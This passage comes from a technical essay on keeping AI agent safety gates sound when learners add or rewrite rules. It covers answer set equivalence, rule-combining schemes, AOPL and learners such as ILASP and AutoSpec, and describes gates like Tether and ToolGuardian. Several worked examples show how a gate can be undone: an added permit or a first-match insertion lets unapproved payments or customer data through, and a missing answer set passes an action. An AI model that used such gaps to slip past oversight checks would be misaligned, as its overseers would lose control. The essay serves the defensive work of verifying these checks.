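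Eiter and colleagues show that the same thing can happen without "or". It also happens in the running example if the "not" in Rule 1 ("block if destructive and not temporary") becomes default negation. Classical logic allows dropping "temporary" from Rule 2, which leaves "block if destructive and in a system path". With default negation, this change is still correct for every combination of facts. If "temporary" is among the facts, the original Rule 2 blocks a destructive action in a system path; otherwise, Rule 1 does. The two versions are therefore uniformly equivalent.

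Suppose the system moves the target of every blocked deletion into a quarantine folder that it empties overnight, and a learner adds the rule "temporary if block". An agent then proposes a destructive action in a system path. With the shortened Rule 2, there is one answer set, in which the action is blocked and its target is temporary. With the original Rule 2, there is no answer set. If the guess leaves out "temporary", Rule 1 derives "block", and the new rule then derives "temporary", contradicting the guess. If the guess includes "temporary", Rule 1 no longer applies, and Rule 2 can derive "block" only from "temporary", which can itself be derived only from "block", so neither is derived. The surrounding code determines what the gate does when there is no answer set. A gate that only checks whether "block" is among the conclusions might let the action through.

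In the propositional setting, a small program computed each atom, and no rule could conclude that a file was temporary. The solver's proof covered every case that could arise. Once rules can conclude atoms that other rules test, two rule sets that agree in every case can still differ after the same addition to both.

### The logic of here-and-there

Lifschitz, Pearce and Valverde (2001) proved in *Strongly equivalent logic programs* that two rule sets are strongly equivalent exactly when they are equivalent in an older logic called here-and-there. This makes it possible to check strong equivalence without testing each of the infinitely many rule sets that someone could add.

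In classical logic, one set of true atoms describes a situation. Here-and-there logic uses two sets, called "here" and "there", and every atom that is true here must also be true there. Informally, "there" is the guess about the final conclusions, and "here" is the part of the guess that the rules have supported so far. "Not p" holds only if p is false there, meaning p is not part of the guess. A rule must hold in both sets.

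In this logic, "p or not p" can fail. If p is true there but not here, p lacks support, and "not p" is false because p is part of the guess. So shortening Rule 2, which relied on every file being either temporary or not temporary, fails under strong equivalence. The merged rule G relied on the same assumption, so it isn't strongly equivalent to the original rules either.

Other simplifications preserve strong equivalence, such as deleting a rule that another rule subsumes. Lin and Chen (2007), in *Discovering Classes of Strongly Equivalent Logic Programs*, used a computer to search for exact conditions under which one can delete or replace rules in small groups, whatever the rest of the program contains. One can always delete a single rule if one of its positive conditions also appears in its conclusion or under "not", as in "block if approved and not approved". Any other rule affects the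 result of at least one program.

Hudson Turner restated the test in terms of the reduct, which makes it easy to carry out by hand. His version uses pairs of sets (X, Y) with X ⊆ Y. A pair belongs to a rule set if Y satisfies the rules in the classical sense and X satisfies their reduct for the guess Y. Two rule sets are strongly equivalent exactly when the same pairs belong to both.

The two atoms "approved" and "block" give nine possible pairs. For each Y, the table lists the sets X that form a pair with it.

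| Y | X for P ("block if not approved") | X for Q ("block") |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | none | none |
| {approved} | ∅, {approved} | none |
| {block} | {block} | {block} |
| {block, approved} | ∅, {approved}, {block}, {block, approved} | {block}, {block, approved} |

When the guess contains "approved", as in the last row, the reduct of P is empty, so every X satisfies it. The reduct of Q is still "block", so X must contain "block". In total, P has seven pairs and Q has three, so they are not strongly equivalent.

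The table also gives the answer sets. Y is an answer set if the only X in its row is Y itself, because any smaller X would mean that Y contains something unsupported. By this test, P and Q each have exactly one answer set, {block}.

Adding rules can only remove pairs, because the enlarged rule set's pairs are those that belong to both the old rules and the new ones. Adding the fact "approved" removes every pair in which X lacks "approved". In the second row, P has only {approved} left, which becomes its answer set. In the last row, Q has only {block, approved} left, which becomes its answer set. P still has the smaller set {approved} in that row, so {block, approved} is not an answer set of P.

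This explains one half of the theorem. If two rule sets have the same pairs, any addition removes the same pairs from both, so their answer sets remain equal. For the other half, Eiter and colleagues give a recipe that turns a mismatched pair into an addition that separates the two rule sets:

- If Y satisfies only one of the rule sets, add every atom in Y as a fact.
- If Y satisfies both, add every atom in X as a fact. For the atoms that are in Y but not in X, add rules that make each of them imply all the others.

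For P and Q, the mismatched pair ({approved}, {approved}) gives the fact "approved" as the addition. For Rule 2 and its shortened version, one mismatched pair has X = {destructive, system path} and Y = {destructive, system path, temporary, block}. The recipe adds the two facts in X and the rules "temporary if block" and "block if temporary", although adding "temporary if block" to the facts is enough in this case. A counterexample to strong equivalence is therefore an addition that someone could make, and a reviewer can read and judge it.

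The construction adds only facts and rules with a single condition, so a learner restricted to these can make two equal rule sets differ whenever an unrestricted learner can. Restricting the length of learned rules therefore gives no protection, but restricting which atoms they mention can prevent the difference.

For uniform equivalence of finite rule sets, Eiter and colleagues compare fewer pairs. For each Y, they keep (Y, Y) and the pairs whose X is as large as possible without being all of Y. The version with "notify or log" has five pairs, and the version with two default rules has the same five plus (∅, {notify, log}). The extra pair drops out because {notify} and {log}, which are larger than the empty set, also form pairs with {notify, log}. The remaining pairs match, so the two versions are uniformly equivalent.

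### Checking strong equivalence with a SAT solver

The number of pairs grows quickly, reaching 3²⁴, or about 282 billion, with 24 atoms. An ordinary SAT solver can still search through them. Lin and Chen use a translation that Fangzhen Lin published in 2002, and Pearce and colleagues give a similar one. Each atom p gets a copy p′, where p means "true here" and p′ means "true there". The formula p → p′ ensures that whatever is true here is also true there.

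Each rule becomes two implications. In the first, the positive conditions and the conclusion use the original atoms, while every atom under "not" uses its copy. In the second, all atoms use their copies. With a for "approved" and b for "block", the two rule sets become:

P: (¬a′ → b) ∧ (¬a′ → b′)

Q: b ∧ b′

The solver then looks for an assignment that satisfies a → a′ and b → b′ but makes exactly one of the two formulas true. It might return a and a′ true and b and b′ false. This is the pair ({approved}, {approved}), and the recipe turns it into the fact "approved". If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", the two rule sets are strongly equivalent, and the solver can produce the same kind of certificate as before. The translation only doubles the number of atoms, so 24 atoms become 48 variables. (The tool anthem extends this approach to rules with variables.)

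### Why the stronger claim can be cheaper to check

For rules with "or" in their conclusions, strong equivalence is the easiest notion to check, even though it covers the most additions. The table gives the complexity of checking each notion for three kinds of rules. Each problem is complete for the class shown, except for the polynomial-time entries.

| Notion | "Or" in conclusions, with "not" | No "or", with "not" | Neither |
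|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Π₂ᵖ | coNP | polynomial time |
| Uniform | Π₂ᵖ | coNP | polynomial time |
| Relativised, uniform or strong | Π₂ᵖ | coNP | coNP |
| Strong | coNP | coNP | polynomial time |

The class Π₂ᵖ contains problems of the form "for every choice of values for one set of variables, is there a choice of values for a second set that satisfies a condition?" A coNP problem has only the "for every" part. Computer scientists generally believe Π₂ᵖ problems are harder than coNP ones, because a solver may have to run a second search for each candidate the first search finds.

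The difference comes from the evidence needed to refute each claim. A single mismatched pair refutes strong equivalence, and a program can quickly check that the pair belongs to one rule set and not the other. Refuting ordinary equivalence requires an answer set of one rule set that is not an answer set of the other. To confirm that Y is an answer set, a program has to rule out every smaller X that satisfies the reduct, which can require a search of its own when rules have "or" in their conclusions. Uniform equivalence needs a similar search to confirm that X is as large as possible. Strong equivalence avoids this second search because, for any mismatched pair, some addition gives the two rule sets different answer sets.

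If no rule has "or" in its conclusion, the other notions don't need the second search either. The reduct then consists of plain if-then rules, and a program can find the smallest set that satisfies them by applying them until nothing new follows. Checking any of the notions is then in coNP, like checking the equivalence of propositional rule sets.

This suggests checking strong equivalence first. If it holds, the rewrite is safe under every later addition, so nobody needs to work out what the learner may write. If it fails, the solver returns an addition that makes the two rule sets differ. Showing that the learner could never write that addition doesn't prove the rewrite safe, because there may be others. Checking relativised equivalence settles the question for the atoms that the learner may use. For rules without "or" and "not", this restriction raises the complexity of the check from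 polynomial time to coNP.

None of the four notions covers deletions. If someone later removes Rule 1, Rule 2 and its shortened version still behave differently, as they did under classical logic. Eiter and colleagues mention Katsumi Inoue and Chiaki Sakama's notion of update equivalence, which allows specified deletions as well as additions. They expect a simple test for it to be much harder to find. This gap matters for learners that revise old rules as well as writing new ones, as some inductive logic programming systems (which learn logical rules from examples) do.

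### Agent policies written as answer set programs

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) describes a system that uses answer set programming to decide which software tools an AI agent may install and which calls to those tools it may make. Its rules contain denials, exceptions and limits on combinations of actions. One rule denies a tool that can both run shell commands and access the network. The solver Clingo computes the decisions from facts about each tool, drawn from its description, system calls, behaviour in a test environment and source code.

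Ravindran and Deochake wrote the same intended policy in three forms: an answer set program, ordinary Python code with risk scores, and instructions for a language model. They tested them on eight harmless tools and eight malicious variants. The results show why equivalence between versions of a policy matters, although none of their four research questions concerns it. With facts from the first three sources, each form rejected six malicious tools and no harmless ones. When they added facts from the source code without changing the rules, the answer set program rejected seven malicious tools and two harmless ones, while the Python code rejected all eight malicious tools and five harmless ones.

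In a separate test of 20 tool-use scenarios, all three forms produced the correct decision every time. Ravindran and Deochake caution that the set is small and that they designed the scenarios and the rules together. Like the month of replayed logs, this test doesn't show how the three forms would differ on other facts.

Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, use a language model to write the answer set program itself. Claude Opus 4.7 translates a policy once, such as an airline's written baggage rules, into a program. For each customer question, a second language model extracts the relevant facts, such as the weight of a bag, and Clingo computes the answer. On 300 baggage questions, this method gave the exact fee 94% to 100% of the time with the three larger extraction models. The same models reached at most 38% when they read the policy and answered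 directly. On income tax, the method reached only 31% with every model. Nair and colleagues note that the translation does not always cover the whole policy.

The evaluation measures accuracy and how well it holds up when a question is reworded, but it doesn't compare two versions of a program. Such a comparison would be useful whenever the airline changes its policy document or a newer model translates it again. The second model adds only facts of the kinds listed in a fixed schema, so the relevant notion would be uniform equivalence relative to the atoms in that schema. Strong equivalence would be stricter than this design needs, and ordinary equivalence would cover only the case where the system has no facts about the customer.

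For 94 of the 300 baggage questions, the program had two or three answer sets because the policy did not specify which bag should travel free. Nair and colleagues added an instruction to choose the cheapest. A rewrite that lost one of those answer sets could raise a customer's fee while still returning an answer that the written policy permits. A test that checked only whether the policy permits the answer would miss the change.

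## Which safety properties survive an added rule

An administrator who lets a learner add rules usually has a simpler concern than equivalence, such as whether a gate that never allows an unapproved payment today will still never allow one after the next addition. The administrator could prove this invariant again each time, but sometimes a single proof covers every later addition, depending on how the system combines its rules into a decision.

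### Rule-combining schemes

A rule-combining scheme has a default, for cases that no rule matches, and a way to settle conflicts when a permitting rule and a forbidding rule both match. *Expressiveness and Convertibility of Rule-Based Access Control Policies* (Masoumzadeh, Narendran and Iyer, 2026) gives the allowed set for the common schemes. Let Y be the set of cases that at least one permitting rule matches, and N the set of cases that at least one forbidding rule matches. Y \ N is the set of cases in Y but not in N.

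| Default | If rules conflict | Allowed set | Can an added permit open a case in N? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Forbid wins | Y \ N | No |
| Block | Permit wins | Y | Yes |
| Allow | Forbid wins | All cases \ N | No |
| Allow | Permit wins | (All cases \ N) ∪ Y | Yes |
| Block | First matching rule wins | Depends on the order | Yes, if it comes first |

AWS's gate uses the scheme in the first row, and the two example rules about destructive actions use the scheme in the third. Under the scheme in the second row, forbidding rules have no effect.

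### Two short proofs

Take the first row, where A(P) = Y \ N, and suppose someone adds a rule that matches the cases in a set R.

- **An added forbid only shrinks the allowed set.** The new allowed set is Y \ (N ∪ R), which is A(P) without the cases in R.
- **An added permit never reaches a forbidden case.** The new allowed set is (Y ∪ R) \ N. It may be larger than A(P), but it contains nothing from N.

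Additions never remove anything from N, so a forbidden case stays blocked after any number of them, in any order. (The theorem that Disselkoen and colleagues proved in Lean, that a matching forbid always leads to denial, is the machine-checked version for Cedar.)

This makes it important how an administrator writes an invariant into the rules. Here are two ways to ensure "no payment without approval":

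- Version 1 permits payments that a manager has approved.
- Version 2 contains the same rule and also forbids payments that no manager has approved.

The two versions are equivalent, and a solver will confirm the invariant for both. But like the two refund policies discussed earlier, they differ once someone adds a permit rule. If a learner adds "permit payments under $20", Version 1 allows a $15 invoice to be paid without approval, because its invariant held only while no rule permitted such payments. Version 2 still blocks the payment.

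A solver can check whether an invariant will survive any added rule with a slight change to the usual query. Let B be the set of cases that the invariant rules out. The usual query searches B for a case that the rule set allows, while the stronger query searches B for a case that no forbidding rule matches. If there is none, no added rule can break the invariant. Otherwise, a new permit that matches such a case will break it, so the test is exact as long as the learner may write any permit. The stronger query is no harder to solve than the usual one.

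Gheorghiu (2026), in *Verification of Robust Properties for Access Control Policies*, makes a similar distinction for policies written as plain if-then rules without default negation. A permission that cannot be derived from the current policy may become derivable when a rule is added. Gheorghiu therefore uses a stronger negation, under which "not p" means that any extension of the policy that derives p also derives every other statement. Properties built this way, once verified, hold for every extension, and Gheorghiu reduces the check to a proof search in a small logic programming language. There is no implementation yet. The guarantee also differs from that of an overriding forbid, because a bad rule can still be added and make the policy derive every permission. Somebody therefore has to test for this before deploying a new rule.

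Neither of the two short proofs covers deletions, since deleting or narrowing a forbidding rule can shrink N. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, offer some protection here. Tether is a monitor from Google DeepMind that runs an agent's shell commands in a sandbox, works out what they do and checks the effects against a policy. One policy can include another through a "require" clause, and the combination then allows an action only if both policies do. In Lean, Sistla and colleagues proved that when the required policy denies an action, the combination denies it too, whatever its local rules and default. A learner could delete every local rule without lifting that prohibition, provided it cannot edit the required policy or the clause that includes it. (A "grant" clause, by contrast, only loosens the default for actions that no local rule matches.)

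### First-match lists

In a first-match list, the position of an added rule matters as much as its content. Suppose a gate for outgoing mail has two rules:

1. Block messages that contain customer data and leave the company.
2. Allow all messages.

The user often writes to a supplier, so a learner inserts "allow messages to the supplier" at the top of the rule list. The agent then sends the supplier a spreadsheet of customer addresses. The old first rule would have blocked the message, but the gate stops at the new rule, which matches first. If the learner had added the rule at the bottom, it would have changed nothing.

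Masoumzadeh and colleagues compute the allowed set of such a list by starting with the empty set and going from the last rule to the first, adding the cases that each permit matches and removing the cases that each forbid matches. The top rule is applied last, so it overrides everything below it. A new rule therefore decides exactly the cases that it matches and no rule above it matches. Prohibitions at the top of the list survive if the system only lets the learner insert rules below them. However, a learned forbid may do nothing if it is inserted below a broad permit.

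One reason to still use first-match lists is that they can express any policy, even if the conditions never use "not". Masoumzadeh and colleagues prove that rules without "not" can express only *convex* policies when the default is "block" and forbids override allows. If a convex policy allows one case and also allows a second in which the same atoms and some more are true, it allows every case in between.

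The running example isn't convex. It allows a harmless action on a permanent file outside the system paths, where no atom is true. It also allows a destructive action on a temporary file there. But it blocks the case in between, a destructive action on a permanent file. A first-match list can express this without "not":

1. Block if destructive and in a system path.
2. Allow if destructive and temporary.
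3. Block if destructive.
4. Allow everything.

Deciding whether a first-match list has an equivalent with overriding forbids and no "not" is coNP-complete, as is deciding equivalence itself. Three cases like those above are enough to show that a list has no such equivalent. If conditions may use "not", every list has an equivalent in which forbids override, because permitting rules alone can then describe any allowed set. A system that allows "not" in its conditions can therefore have prohibitions that survive added rules and still express every policy.

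### Exceptions and priorities

Other languages let whoever writes a rule decide which rules it overrides. One is AOPL, the Authorization and Obligation Policy Language, which Michael Gelfond and Jorge Lobo introduced in 2008. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) extends it with penalties for breaking rules. AOPL has strict rules and defeasible ones, which are marked "normally" and may have exceptions. A strict rule always overrides a defeasible rule that it conflicts with. The statement prefer(d₁, d₂) makes the defeasible rule d₁ override the defeasible rule d₂ whenever d₁'s condition holds. A policy's translation into an answer set program defines what the policy implies.

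Tummala and Inclezan's example is a self-driving agent. One defeasible rule, which we can call d₁, does not permit the agent to exceed the speed limit by more than 5 mph where the limit is under 55. Suppose a learner adds two lines:

- d₂: normally, speeding is permitted if there is an injured passenger on board.
- prefer(d₂, d₁).

Before the new rule, the policy prohibited driving at 65 mph in a 45 mph zone. With the new rule, it permits this when an injured passenger is on board. A reviewer would still find the prohibition unchanged in the policy, but it no longer applies in this case.

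If the learner omits the second line, neither rule overrides the other. The program then has two answer sets, one that permits the speeding and one that prohibits it. Tummala and Inclezan regard such ambiguity as a likely flaw in a policy and leave handling it to future work. A gate that blocks only actions prohibited in every answer set would therefore let the car speed.

A strict prohibition, such as the same traffic policy's ban on rolling over a stop sign, is safer because no defeasible exception can override it. But if the learner could write strict rules, it could add a strict permission to roll over the sign, and the policy would have no answer set whenever both rules applied. For strict prohibitions to survive added rules, the system must limit the learner to defeasible rules, and the conditions of the prohibitions must not depend on anything those rules can conclude. Even then, AOPL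 only establishes what the policy prohibits. Tummala and Inclezan's planner may break a rule to reach an urgent goal, choosing the plan with the lowest penalty, so guaranteeing that a prohibited action never happens would still require a gate that blocks it.

### Growing policies and missing facts

Tschantz and Krishnamurthi (2006), in *Towards Reasonability Properties for Access-Control Policy Languages*, study how decisions change when a policy grows and when a request contains more information. They call a language *monotonic* if adding a rule or sub-policy never turns a grant into a refusal. A simplified version of XACML, a standard language for access policies, is not monotonic. In their example, a policy lets everyone read a log, and adding a rule that excludes doctors takes away doctors' access.

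Monotonicity preserves permissions when rules are added, so it is the wrong property for someone who cares about prohibitions. A scheme in which permits always override forbids is monotonic, but a new permit can cancel an existing prohibition. No scheme can fully protect both, because any added rule that changes a decision either grants a request that was refused or refuses one that was granted. Letting forbids override permits is a compromise that preserves explicit prohibitions but allows new rules to change permissions and default refusals.

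Tschantz and Krishnamurthi also define *safety*, in a narrower sense than usual. A language is safe if leaving facts out of a request never gains access that the full request would not get. XACML fails here as well. If the system does not know that the reader is a doctor, the rule about doctors doesn't match, and the reader sees the log. This is a real gap in the protection that a forbid gives. The second proof shows that added permits cannot unblock a case in N, but an incomplete description can put a forbidden action in the wrong case. Errors can do something similar. Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error during evaluation, so a forbid that fails in this way blocks nothing. (Cedar's validator can rule out type errors in advance.)

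Languages based on first-order logic avoid the problem with missing facts. They treat the policy as a set of formulas and grant a request only if the formulas and the known facts together prove the permission. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi prove that such languages are safe in their sense. But in these languages an added prohibition can create a permission. Consider a university with two rules:

- Faculty members may assign grades.
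- Anyone who is not a faculty member may enrol in courses.

A student asks to enrol, and the request doesn't mention whether the student is also on the faculty. The system cannot prove that the student is not on the faculty, so it does not grant the request. Someone then adds the rule "students may not assign grades". Faculty may assign grades, so a student on the faculty would both have and lack that permission. Because this is a contradiction, the rules now imply that no student is on the faculty, and the system can prove that this student may enrol.

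The paper discusses all three rules together as an example of a policy that one cannot understand rule by rule. The policy lacks what the paper calls *independent composition*, the property that the separate rules' decisions on a request determine the whole policy's decision. The two short proofs depend on this property and assume that an added rule matches a fixed set of cases R without changing what any other rule matches.

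### When prohibitions make the task impossible

If a policy blocks actions by default and its forbid rules override its permit rules, adding any number of learned forbid rules preserves every "never" property, because those rules can only reduce the set of allowed actions. Even blocking every action would violate no prohibition, but each added rule may block an action the agent needs.

Rules that are reasonable on their own can together make a task impossible. Suppose an agent compiles a weekly report from customer records and delivers it either as an email attachment or by uploading it to a shared folder. After one incident, a learner forbids attachments. After another, it forbids uploads by an agent that has read customer records. Each rule alone leaves a way to deliver the report, but together they leave none. Both rules pass a narrowing test, such as the one in Progent (a system that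 restricts agents' tool calls), because they only shrink the set of allowed actions. An invariant such as "the agent may sometimes send email" would also hold. Catching the problem requires stating that the whole task must remain possible and checking this after each added rule.

In AOPL, a policy can oblige an agent to do something that it does not permit, because the language does not link obligations to permissions. The traffic policy strictly obliges the car to stop when pedestrians are crossing. If a learner added a rule that stopping on a bridge is not permitted, the car could not obey both rules when pedestrians are crossing on a bridge. Policy writers can add rules that connect "not permitted" with "obliged not to", but they have to remember to do so.

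When permissions have usage limits, widening one can block a task that was possible before. In the example from *Agenra*, an agent must delete A and then B. Its first permission covers one deletion of B, and its second covers one deletion of A. The system counts each action against the first matching permission that has uses left. If someone widens the first permission to cover either object, deleting A uses it up, and the agent can no longer delete B. Worse, it can now delete A twice. The two short proofs do not apply here because they treat each decision as independent of earlier ones.

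*Agenra* treats keeping old workflows and excluding forbidden effects as separate properties, and neither implies the other. For example, appending a second permission to delete A preserves every old workflow but lets the agent delete A twice. The paper proves that raising a quota, appending permissions, and swapping neighbouring permissions that never match the same action all preserve every old workflow. The proof assumes that the system handles one call at a time and that the tools return the same results under both policies. For other revisions with finite quotas, Lean checks a proposed correspondence between the old and new usage counts.

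The researchers tried these checks on 51 revisions they had written themselves. The checks certified all 21 that preserved the workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. That is a good result on a small set, though a revision that fails the checks may still be harmless. In an application that sends reports, the checks also certified a higher sending quota, which preserved every workflow but allowed a second approved send. Whether the second send is acceptable depends on the task.

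### Conservative extension

Sometimes an addition shouldn't change any existing decision. If an agent gets a new tool for booking meeting rooms, the rules for that tool shouldn't affect refunds. Such an addition is a *conservative extension*, meaning that every conclusion of the enlarged rule set that uses only the old vocabulary already followed from the old rules. Lierler's rewrites were conservative extensions for answer sets. A conservative extension preserves prohibitions and permissions, including prohibitions that held only by default, because it adds no new conclusion about an old action.

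Take the original two rules about destructive actions, read as classical if-then statements, and add two more:

- Flag an action if it is destructive and the file is temporary.
- Block an action if it is flagged.

"Flagged" is a new atom. Each addition on its own is conservative over the original rules, because the first only produces flags and, without it, the second has no flags to act on. Together they imply "block if destructive and temporary", a new conclusion in the old vocabulary. As a result, the agent can no longer clean up its temporary files. A reviewer who tests each addition against the original rules will approve both. The reviewer should instead test the second against the rule set that already includes the first, with "flagged" now part of the old vocabulary.

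For propositional rules, the test is whether every assignment to the old atoms that satisfies the old rules extends to an assignment that also satisfies the new ones, which is a Π₂ᵖ problem. The problem becomes much harder for rules about objects and their relations. Most of the research concerns description logics, which are restricted languages for defining classes of objects, used for example in medical vocabularies with hundreds of thousands of terms. *Inseparability and Conservative Extensions of Description Logic Ontologies* (Botoeva, Konev and colleagues, 2018) surveys the results. For EL, a very simple description logic, polynomial-time algorithms exist if no definition is circular.

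In richer languages, the test takes double-exponential time, which grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. At n = 10, that is a number with 309 digits. *Conservative Extensions in Horn Description Logics with Inverse Roles* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2020) shows that the test is complete for this class in a family of languages without "or" in their conclusions. The test is at least as hard for ALC, a standard description logic with "and", "or" and "not". *Separating Data Examples by Description Logic Concepts with Restricted Signatures* (2021) proves a triple-exponential lower bound if the added rules may also name even one individual object. *Conservative Extensions in Guarded and Two-Variable Fragments* (2017) notes that no algorithm can decide the question in full first-order logic. These are worst cases, but they make it unattractive to run a general test on every rule that a learner proposes.

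Restricting the form of the new rules makes safety easier to check. In classical logic, additions are always conservative if each one is an if-then rule that concludes only a new atom, because making all the new atoms true satisfies every such rule. A program can check this by reading the conclusions. This restriction is not enough with default negation. For example, the rule "x if not x" concludes only the new atom x, but adding it leaves the whole rule set without an answer set.

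## How learners propose rules and what their own tests establish

A learner that writes safety rules usually works from examples, such as logged actions that reviewers have labelled safe or unsafe. Inductive logic programming (ILP) is the branch of machine learning that turns examples into logical rules. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, describe its input as positive examples, negative examples, and background knowledge, which contains facts and rules that the learner takes as given. The learner searches for rules that, together with the background knowledge, imply every positive example and no negative one.

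Suppose reviewers have labelled four actions, and the learner has to work out when to block. The unsafe actions are the positive examples.

| Action | Destructive | Temporary | System path | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photographs | Yes | No | No | Unsafe |
| Delete a system library | Yes | No | Yes | Unsafe |
| Delete a cached download | Yes | Yes | No | Safe |
| List a system folder | No | No | Yes | Safe |

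The shortest rule that fits is "block if destructive and not temporary", which is Rule 1 of the running example. Rules 1 and 2 together fit equally well, because none of the four actions is destructive and aimed at a temporary file in a system path. Most ILP systems choose the shorter option, so the learner returns Rule 1 alone, the same shortened rule that failed the equivalence check.

A learner must generalize beyond its examples to be useful. In access control, *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs* (2014) presents an algorithm whose learned rules may grant permissions that never appear in the log. The learner has no data for judging whether those extra permissions are safe.

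Because the number of possible rules is usually enormous, the user limits which atoms and how many conditions a rule may contain. Failed candidates can narrow the search further. Popper, which Cropper and Morel (2020) introduced in *Learning programs by learning from failures*, repeatedly generates a candidate, tests it on the examples and rules out others that must fail for the same reason. "Block if destructive" wrongly covers the cached download, so Popper discards it and every more general rule. "Block if destructive and in a system path" misses the photographs, and adding conditions can't make it cover them, so Popper discards it and every version with more conditions.

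### Imposing a safety property on the search

An ILP learner can be given requirements as well as examples. Cropper and Dumančić describe a learner of banking rules whose background knowledge includes the constraint that two companies with the same parent may not lend to each other. In *Safety Properties of Inductive Logic Programming*, Leech, Schoots and Skalse (2020) propose guaranteeing a safety property in the same way, by writing it in first-order logic and adding it to the background knowledge.

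How much this guarantees depends on which cases the learner tests the constraint against. ILASP, which Law, Russo and Broda (2020) describe in *The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs*, combines the candidate rules with the background knowledge and the facts of each example. If no two companies in the data share a parent, the rule "any company may lend to any other" doesn't violate the constraint, so the constraint has no effect. Similarly, the constraint "every destructive action in a system path is blocked" would not have changed the result above, because the only such action in the table is deleting the system library, which Rule 1 blocks.

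If the property is itself a blocking rule, the simplest remedy is to deploy it alongside the learned rules in a gate where forbid rules override permit rules. Otherwise, one can add an artificial example for every case the property covers. A property that fixes two atoms covers two cases when there are three atoms in total, but 4,194,304 when there are 24. A more practical method, counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), uses a solver to find a case that violates the property, adds that case to the examples and reruns the learner, repeating until the solver finds no violation. Here, the solver would return a destructive action on a temporary file in a system path, the learner would have to add a second rule, and the solver would then find no further violation.

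Learners that tolerate noise weaken such requirements. Because some labels are wrong, ILASP can attach a penalty to each example and minimise the length of the rules plus the penalties of the examples they get wrong. Suppose the data contain ten copies of each action in the table and one unsafe deletion of a temporary file in a system path, all with a penalty of 2. Rule 1 has three literals, including its conclusion, so using it alone gives a total of 3 + 2 = 5. Adding "block if destructive and in a system path" removes the error but raises the total to 3 + 3 = 6. The learner therefore keeps the shorter version and treats the unsafe deletion as noise. An infinite penalty prevents this because the rules must then cover the example (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026, *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*).

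Leech and colleagues identify two more weaknesses. Probabilistic ILP can produce rules that contradict the background knowledge, including any safety property placed there. Some search methods are also incomplete, meaning they may miss a solution that exists, so the user can't conclude from a failed search that the requirement is too strict.

The hard constraint may be wrong. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (Sarghaleh and Hazrati, 2026) checked "always deny" clauses that a person and three language models had written from the prose of five public access policies. Depending on the writer, 50% to 70% of the clauses that faithfully transcribed an explicit restriction still blocked something the policy grants, usually because a sentence such as "only managers may approve" applied to one section of the document, while rules elsewhere granted the same permission to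 others. Without a check, the four sets of clauses would have blocked between 16% and 78% of everything the policies grant. Twelve of the models' clauses matched no request and so blocked nothing, which is why a check for wrongful denials did not flag them.

### Checking and editing learned rules

At a 2021 workshop, Leech and colleagues argued that inductive logic programming (ILP) could be safer than deep learning in domains whose data are already symbolic, largely because people and programs can read its output.

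The verification method applies to Datalog, a language of if-then rules with variables but without nested data structures. To check whether learned rules satisfy a Datalog specification, the method adds the specification's negation to the rules and applies resolution, the form of reasoning behind clause learning. If this produces a contradiction, the specification holds.

Take the learned rule "block X if X is destructive and X is permanent" and the specification "block X if X is destructive and X is in a system path". The negation introduces an arbitrary action a that is destructive, in a system path and not blocked. The learned rule can't derive "block a" because nothing implies that a is permanent. There is no contradiction, so the specification fails, and a is a counterexample. With the rule "block X if X is destructive", the contradiction would follow at once. Unlike a test on examples,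 this check covers every possible action. (Rules with default negation, which ILASP can learn, need other methods.)

If the learned rules don't satisfy the specification, one can often add it to them as another clause without running the learner again. Leech and colleagues regard this as the smallest possible edit, if the result stays consistent. Deep learning has no comparable operation, since changing a network's weights gives little control over what else changes. But an added clause can block necessary work, and if the rules use default negation, conclusions that followed before the addition may no longer follow.

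They were pessimistic about combining ILP with neural networks. They acknowledged that ILP performed far worse than neural networks on almost all tasks, but thought existing hybrids tended to lose the properties that made ILP attractive.

Several later hybrids avoid much of this loss because they use a network to find the rules but still produce an ordinary rule set. *ALBI* (2026) replaces Popper's candidate generator with a language model and solves all 30 tasks in a standard set, as Popper does. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) describes a network trained on millions of synthetic formulas, whose output is converted into a readable propositional rule. People can check and edit these rules as Leech and colleagues describe, however they were found. The objection still applies when a network supplies the facts, because a proof about the rules doesn't show that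 those facts are correct. *ALBI* also calls the Prolog system that tests its candidates a "formal verifier", but that system tests them only on examples.

Leech and colleagues also suggested using ILP to turn examples of safe and unsafe behaviour into readable specifications that people could check and edit. AutoSpec does something similar for AI agents.

### AutoSpec

AutoSpec, which Ma and colleagues published in June 2026, revises expert-written rules. It builds rules from a library of atoms, which Ma and colleagues call predicates. One of them, `near_danger_zone`, checks whether a household robot is approaching a hazard such as a stove or a knife. The system classifies a whole session, or trace, as unsafe if any rule matches any event in it. Reviewers also label whole traces, since they may know that a session went wrong without knowing which action caused the problem.

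Each round has four stages:

1. **Counterexample mining.** The system runs the current rules on the labelled traces and collects the unsafe traces they missed and the safe ones they flagged.
2. **Predicate learning.** ILASP looks for the smallest combination of atoms that separates the missed traces from the false alarms. It only nominates atoms and does not write the rules.
3. **Candidate generation and selection.** The system builds edits from the nominated atoms, scores each resulting rule set on the labelled traces and keeps the best.
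4. **Verification.** The system accepts the best candidate if it scores higher than the current rules, and otherwise stops.

Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that blocks every network call. In the first round, the system finds nine false alarms from package managers and adds an exception for them. In the second, it finds a script that sends credentials out through a subprocess, which the network atom doesn't detect, so it adds a rule against reading credentials and contacting an external host.

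The system has four basic edits, which it can combine. Because the rules only block and the gate allows everything they don't block, each basic edit can either expand the allowed set or shrink it, but not both.

| Edit | Cases blocked | Allowed set |
|---|---|---|
| Add a condition to a rule | Same or fewer | Can only grow |
| Add an exception to a rule | Same or fewer | Can only grow |
| Drop a condition from a rule | Same or more | Can only shrink |
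| Add a rule | Same or more | Can only shrink |

The last two edits therefore preserve every prohibition, and no test is needed to establish this. The first two can break one.

The score that decides between candidates is mainly F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged traces that are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe traces that the rules flag). With TP for unsafe traces flagged, FP for false alarms and FN for unsafe traces missed:

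F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

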